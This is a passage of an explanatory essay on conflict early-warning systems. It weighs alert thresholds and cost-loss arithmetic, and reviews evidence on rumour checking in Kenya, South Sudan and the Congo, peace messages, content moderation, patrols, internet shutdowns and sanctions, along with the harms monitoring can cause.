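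It also helps to set the threshold before an alarming week. In *Optimizing Policymakers’ Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) compared ways of setting warning thresholds using simulated and real data. Thresholds based only on the policymaker's preference between false alarms and missed crises were more stable and did better on new data. A team can record its threshold without publishing it, so that the warring parties don't have a known level to reach or stay under.

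When several districts are at risk at once, choosing a response becomes a budget decision. Mueller and Rauh feed their conflict forecasts into a model that calculates which number of interventions has the lowest combined cost of conflict and intervention. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, by Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri, describes a version for the British foreign ministry that lets officials simulate different policies. These calculations need a figure for how much an intervention achieves, which for most responses is a guess.

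### When the surge may be staged

Suspected manipulation lowers *P*. Suppose the team checks the accounts and thinks there is an even chance that somebody staged the surge. Suppose also that a staged surge carries no information, so the risk of violence after one is the ordinary 2 per cent. The overall chance of violence is then half of 11 per cent plus half of 2 per cent, or about 6.5 per cent. The response that needs 5 per cent is still justified, and remains so until the chance of staging passes about two thirds.

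A fake threat that names a village, however, may endanger people there and push the risk well above 2 per cent. Manipulation also makes responding more harmful if somebody staged the surge to obtain the response, since giving it to them encourages them to stage another. Suspicion of manipulation should therefore count heavily against a response that one party wants, such as troops or sanctions, and hardly at all against a phone call.

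A community that invents a threat may still be right that it is unsafe, which makes the judgement hard. In March 2015 residents of Kenya's Tana Delta heard that strangers were planting bombs near Ngao, a village of the Pokomo, who are mostly farmers. The authorities set up a police camp nearby. *Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015) gives this as an example of false information that frightened communities spread to bring in security forces. Somebody in Kipao, a rival village of Orma cattle herders, then reported that the government was collaborating with Ngao. Kipao also had reason to be afraid, because attackers suspected of coming mainly from Ngao had killed 31 of its residents in December 2012. Boyd and colleagues advise against dismissing such reports quickly.

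### Calls to local contacts

The responses below run roughly from mild to severe. Only a few have been tested against a comparison group of similar people or places that did not get the response.

| Response | Strongest evidence | Effect on violence |
|---|---|---|
| Call to local contacts | Individual cases | Unknown |
| Rumour checking | Surveys before and after, no comparison group | Unknown |
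| Peace messages | An experiment on attitudes, and an association with fewer attacks | Uncertain |
| Removing hateful posts | Comparisons between towns and between countries in peacetime | Small fall in hate crime |
| Patrols after an alert | Case histories | Unknown |
| Internet shutdown | Comparison between more and less connected townships | None found |
| Sanctions or force | Disputed case histories | Disputed |

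Calling someone who lives in the district costs almost nothing and improves later decisions. Suppose contacts report worrying signs, such as strangers gathering or families leaving, in 80 per cent of the cases where violence is coming and in 20 per cent of the false alarms. They would confirm about 29 of the 110 alerts in the example, and about 10 of those would be real. A confirmed alert would then mean a 33 per cent chance of violence, and an unconfirmed one 3 per cent. A response that costs a quarter of the loss it would avert is not justified at 11 per cent, the chance before the call, but becomes reasonable at 33 per cent.

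People in remote areas sent messages claiming that rebels or the army were retaking part of Goma, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A local team asked its contacts that night, and by about one in the morning had established that the messages referred to figures for attacks in a nearby national park. This account comes from James Kataliko, who leads the Congolese project and is quoted in Ayala Iacucci's case study for the project's funder, *The Sentinel Project for Genocide Prevention*.

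### Checking and correcting rumours

The team in Goma was running WikiRumours, software that the Sentinel Project built for its first rumour-checking service, Una Hakika (Swahili for "Are you sure?"). Una Hakika began in October 2013 in the Tana Delta, where massacres between the Orma and the Pokomo had killed an estimated 170 people. Residents reported rumours by phone, text message, email or website. Staff investigated them, and the service sent back the findings. Over two years it carried out 369 investigations and interventions and gained 1,591 subscribers, about one in 15 adults with a mobile phone.

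Surveys in January 2014 and September 2015 suggest that people became better informed. They heard news of neighbouring villages and the county three to four days sooner. The share who had heard something doubtful in the past year fell by 8.8 per cent, and the share who tried to check such reports rose by 6.8 per cent. About a tenth trusted Una Hakika above any other source, which put it behind only radio and television. Boyd and colleagues also report high satisfaction among subscribers, but only 28 per cent answered that survey, and satisfied users were probably more likely to reply.

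The surveys had no comparison villages, so other changes in those 19 months could explain the results. Fewer people died in fighting between the two groups, but the last massacre came nine months before the service started. Boyd and colleagues credit a large security force with ending the killing. Reprisals and murders broke out again in the Hurara area in 2015. Project staff had identified that corridor as high risk in November 2014, while considering whether to expand there.

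The later projects in South Sudan and the Congo were larger. Between 2020 and 2022 subscribers sent in more than 2,900 different rumours, and moderators verified 94.4 per cent of them within 24 hours. That is fast enough to be useful after an alert. The evidence on behaviour is weaker than Ayala Iacucci suggests. Before the project, 41 per cent of people surveyed had ever checked a rumour. Afterwards, 85 per cent of subscribers believed that WikiRumours had helped to stop a harmful rumour. The two figures come from different groups answering different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure a change. The figure of two million people reached counts the whole population of the areas where the projects worked. The funder, Creating Hope in Conflict, calls for better capacity to evaluate impact in its own summary, *Learnings from the Sentinel Project*.

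The need for corrections is easier to demonstrate than their effect. The Sentinel Project's *Survey Findings Critical Insights on Communication Trust and Misinformation in South Sudan* (2025) covers 1,808 people in six towns. Of these, 41.4 per cent admitted passing on rumours about violent conflict without checking them, and nearly half felt unable to tell whether a rumour was true. Forty-nine per cent relied on radio and only 11.3 per cent used social media, so a correction that an aid agency posts on Facebook would miss most people. Forty-six per cent had high trust in information from their own ethnic group, but only 14 per cent had high trust in information from other groups, so a correction from another group might not convince them.

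Rumour checking easily passes the cost-loss test, even without proof that it prevents violence. It is cheap, it works whether a surge is staged or real, and a false alarm wastes only a few phone calls.

### Peace messages

Kenya's 2013 campaign against inflammatory rumours showed that monitoring can prompt peace messages, but not that the messages work. *Trusted authorities can change minds and shift norms during conflict* reports an experiment in Nigeria in which a message from a religious leader made people more willing to accept former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group, back into the community. It also made them more likely to think their neighbours would do the same. The researchers measured attitudes and intentions, not what people did when a former fighter came home.

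In *Online speech and communal conflict*, Schutte, Karell and Barrett matched 22.4 million posts from Koo, an Indian social network popular with Hindu nationalists, by day and state with 99 attacks on Muslims and Christians. Attacks were more frequent after days with more hashtags of "Jai Shri Ram", a devotional phrase that Hindu nationalists have also used as a battle cry. They were less frequent after days with more hashtags naming Kabir, a 15th-century saint associated with harmony between religions. Both links disappeared during internet outages.

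The result for Kabir is the less certain of the two. It was not statistically significant in the simplest analysis, or when the researchers included the last ten months of data. People also chose to write these posts, perhaps because relations were already good that week, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an agency paid for a thousand more. Neither phrase is hate speech, so monitors who rely on a hate speech classifier would miss both, even if it worked perfectly.

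Reviews of the wider field differ in tone. Behavioural Insights Team (2022) found that mass media can change behaviour in conflicts, and that a video only a few minutes long sometimes has effects that last for months. K4D's *Media/Communications on Peacebuilding/Social Cohesion/Changing Prevailing Narratives on Conflict* (2020) found some successes, such as less violence around elections, but also that evidence was limited and results were hard to link to programmes. Neither review gives much help to a team that needs a message to work within days.

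### Removing posts or reducing their reach

The best test of moderation comes from Germany, where a law that took full effect in January 2018 threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared towns where the far-right party AfD had many Facebook followers with towns where it had few. Attacks on refugees had followed similar trends in both groups before the law. Afterwards, attacks fell by 1 per cent more for each additional standard deviation (roughly the distance of a typical town from the average) in AfD followers per head.

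A second comparison, between Germany and a weighted mix of other countries, suggests the law led to about 250 fewer hate crimes a year. Attitudes to refugees did not change. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, so the law probably worked by making it harder for attackers to organise. That fits the idea that online monitoring is most useful against violence that takes several people.

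The effect could easily be smaller in a war, because Germany had working police and courts, and an armed group in Sudan has radios and private channels. Platforms can also show a post to fewer people while somebody checks it. The German study is only indirect evidence that this works, but the step is easy to reverse, so it needs less certainty than deletion.

### Patrols

The Tana Delta shows how little a case history can establish about whether patrols reduce violence. The Kenyan government sent security forces on 13 September 2012, after four attacks had killed 105 people in three weeks. Four days later attackers burned 67 homes in the village of Ozi, and raids in December and January killed another 48 residents. Boyd and colleagues still conclude that the deployment eventually stopped the violence. They may be right, and the toll might have been far higher without the forces, but the dates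 alone can't rule out that the violence ended for other reasons.

A mission with more alerts than patrols could test whether patrols work at little extra cost. It could use a lottery to choose which districts to patrol among those with similar risk, then compare the districts that got a patrol with those that didn't. Because violence is rare, the mission would need about 800 alerts to detect the effect of patrols that halve an 11 per cent risk. With the error rates in the example and 50 districts, that would take nearly three years. Several missions could pool their results to shorten the wait.

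### Internet shutdowns

Governments often justify internet shutdowns as a way to stop violence. In 2025 they imposed 64 shutdowns during protests and political instability in 19 countries, according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report from the digital rights group Access Now.

India shuts down the internet more often than any other country. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that shutdowns there were much more strongly associated with increases in violent collective action than in peaceful protest. Rydzak's explanation is that peaceful protest depends on communication and coordination, while a riot needs less of either. But officials presumably order shutdowns when they expect the worst trouble, so violence could be higher during a shutdown even if the shutdown reduced it.

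Fertig, in *Technology of liberation or control*, dealt with this problem by studying a nationwide shutdown. Six weeks after the 2021 coup, Myanmar's army ordered operators to block all mobile data. Townships with good coverage lost more than those with hardly any, so Fertig could compare the two. Protests fell by about 25 per cent overall, and by a further 8 to 9 per cent for every additional 10,000 connected people in a township. Armed clashes and attacks on civilians showed no corresponding change. Later shutdowns had no clear effect even on protests.

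Schutte and colleagues found that hashtags lost their link with attacks during outages, but this is weak evidence for shutdowns. The finding doesn't show that attacks fell, and the calming hashtags lost their link too.

If a shutdown averts no violence, then *L* is zero and no alert, however reliable, can justify one. A shutdown is certain to do harm. Human Rights Watch's report on shutdowns in India quotes a mother of five employed on a public work scheme in Rajasthan that needs the internet to record attendance and pay wages: "When the internet is shut down, I have no work". A shutdown also cuts off the monitoring team's data and stops online corrections of the rumours that prompted it. Governments may also have motives other than preventing violence. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) found that the pattern of Indian shutdowns fits the targeting of political opponents better than impartial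 responses to threats.

### Sanctions and force

An online index should never be the main reason for sanctions or military force, because both are expensive and can do great harm if the alarm is false. If the alarm has an 11 per cent chance of being right, force would have to avert losses more than nine times its cost. Researchers still dispute whether the intervention in Libya shortened or lengthened the war, so there is no reliable figure for *L*.

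An alert can justify steps towards such a decision, like asking for satellite images or sending an envoy, which may produce evidence of a different quality. The earth walls around El Fasher were evidence of a trapped population and of which army was responsible, and a government that wanted 75 per cent certainty could reasonably have thought it had reached that level.

### Harm that monitoring can do

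Monitoring can hurt people even when nobody responds to an alert. Ayala Iacucci lists the risk of armed groups getting hold of moderators' phone numbers as a serious challenge for WikiRumours, and reports that some communities feared reprisals. Passing on a warning can also put people at risk. In another of Kataliko's stories, an armed group stopped and searched an elderly woman, who told her children. Volunteers took the news to the local army commander, who sent security personnel. Kataliko believes this saved villages, but it could also have marked the woman's family as informers.

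An army that seized a database sorting authors by ethnic group and by the side they support could use it as a list of targets. After the coup in Myanmar, the junta arrested growing numbers of people for political posts on Facebook. Fertig found that the share of posts about politics then fell, most likely because people censored themselves. An outside dashboard tracking anger at the army would have shown tension easing.

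Automatic removal can also silence people who argue against hatred. Most of the harmless Amharic posts that Chala's best classifier flagged were counterspeech. If a platform deleted them after an alert, fewer posts would remain to counter the hateful ones the classifier missed.

Staff may also defer to the software, a risk CDAC raised after its pilot in Sudan. A manager can easily measure deference by adding a few alerts known to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the staff question. Analysts can also write down their own estimate of the danger before they see the software's score.

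### Safeguards

CDAC recommends frameworks such as SAFE AI, which sets out how the humanitarian sector should govern its use of AI. SAFE AI covers a tool from design to deployment and gives affected communities a say throughout. That would address another problem CDAC noticed in Sudan, where local contributors couldn't see what their knowledge had added to the AI's finished output. CDAC describes SAFE AI as a systematic approach but reports no results from it. CDAC Network's *Sudan's information war* found that agencies there lacked shared protocols and a consistent route for passing warnings upwards, and a framework can't supply those.

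Ayala Iacucci recommends that projects rotate hotline numbers, anonymise stored reports, keep a second channel in case the first fails, and pay for privacy audits. WikiRumours keeps anonymous submissions on servers abroad, which makes them harder for a local army to seize.

Deleting data to protect users can make it harder to learn from past alerts. To judge an alert a year later, a team needs to see what prompted it. Hatebase's team protected users by deleting their data, but lost that record. A workable compromise is to keep the text of the posts, the scores and the decision, but delete names and account details once the checks for fake accounts are complete. Anyone can search for the exact words of a public post to find who wrote it, so access to the archive must still be restricted. A team that can't protect the archive should keep only the counts and the log of decisions.

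### What waiting costs

All these checks take time, and officials can always ask for one more. In *Making Peace with Un-Certainty*, Hirblinger, Wählisch and colleagues (2024) question the assumption that more data will remove the uncertainty in conflicts, and ask whether certainty is always worth seeking. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* describes the same trade-off between time and certainty: flood forecasts are less accurate further in advance, so acting early means acting on a weaker forecast.

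In the earlier example, acting immediately on all 110 alerts with the response that costs 1 and averts 20 saves a net 130. Waiting for local contacts and acting only on the 29 alerts they confirm saves 163 if the response works as well after the delay. If the delay halves the benefit, the saving drops to 67. Waiting is better only if the delay reduces the benefit by less than about a sixth.

If the response costs 5, however, acting at once on every alert loses 310, while waiting for confirmation saves 46. Waiting still saves a little if the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth. Cheap responses should therefore start immediately, and expensive ones should wait for a confirming phone call but not for certainty.

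A mission can respond faster if it briefs a patrol and fuels its vehicles while it waits for its contacts to reply, and little is wasted if the alarm turns out to be false. The WikiRumours team in the Congo prepared messages in advance for rumours it expected around elections. When false claims spread in Bunia in 2023 about where displaced people could vote, it issued corrections within hours.
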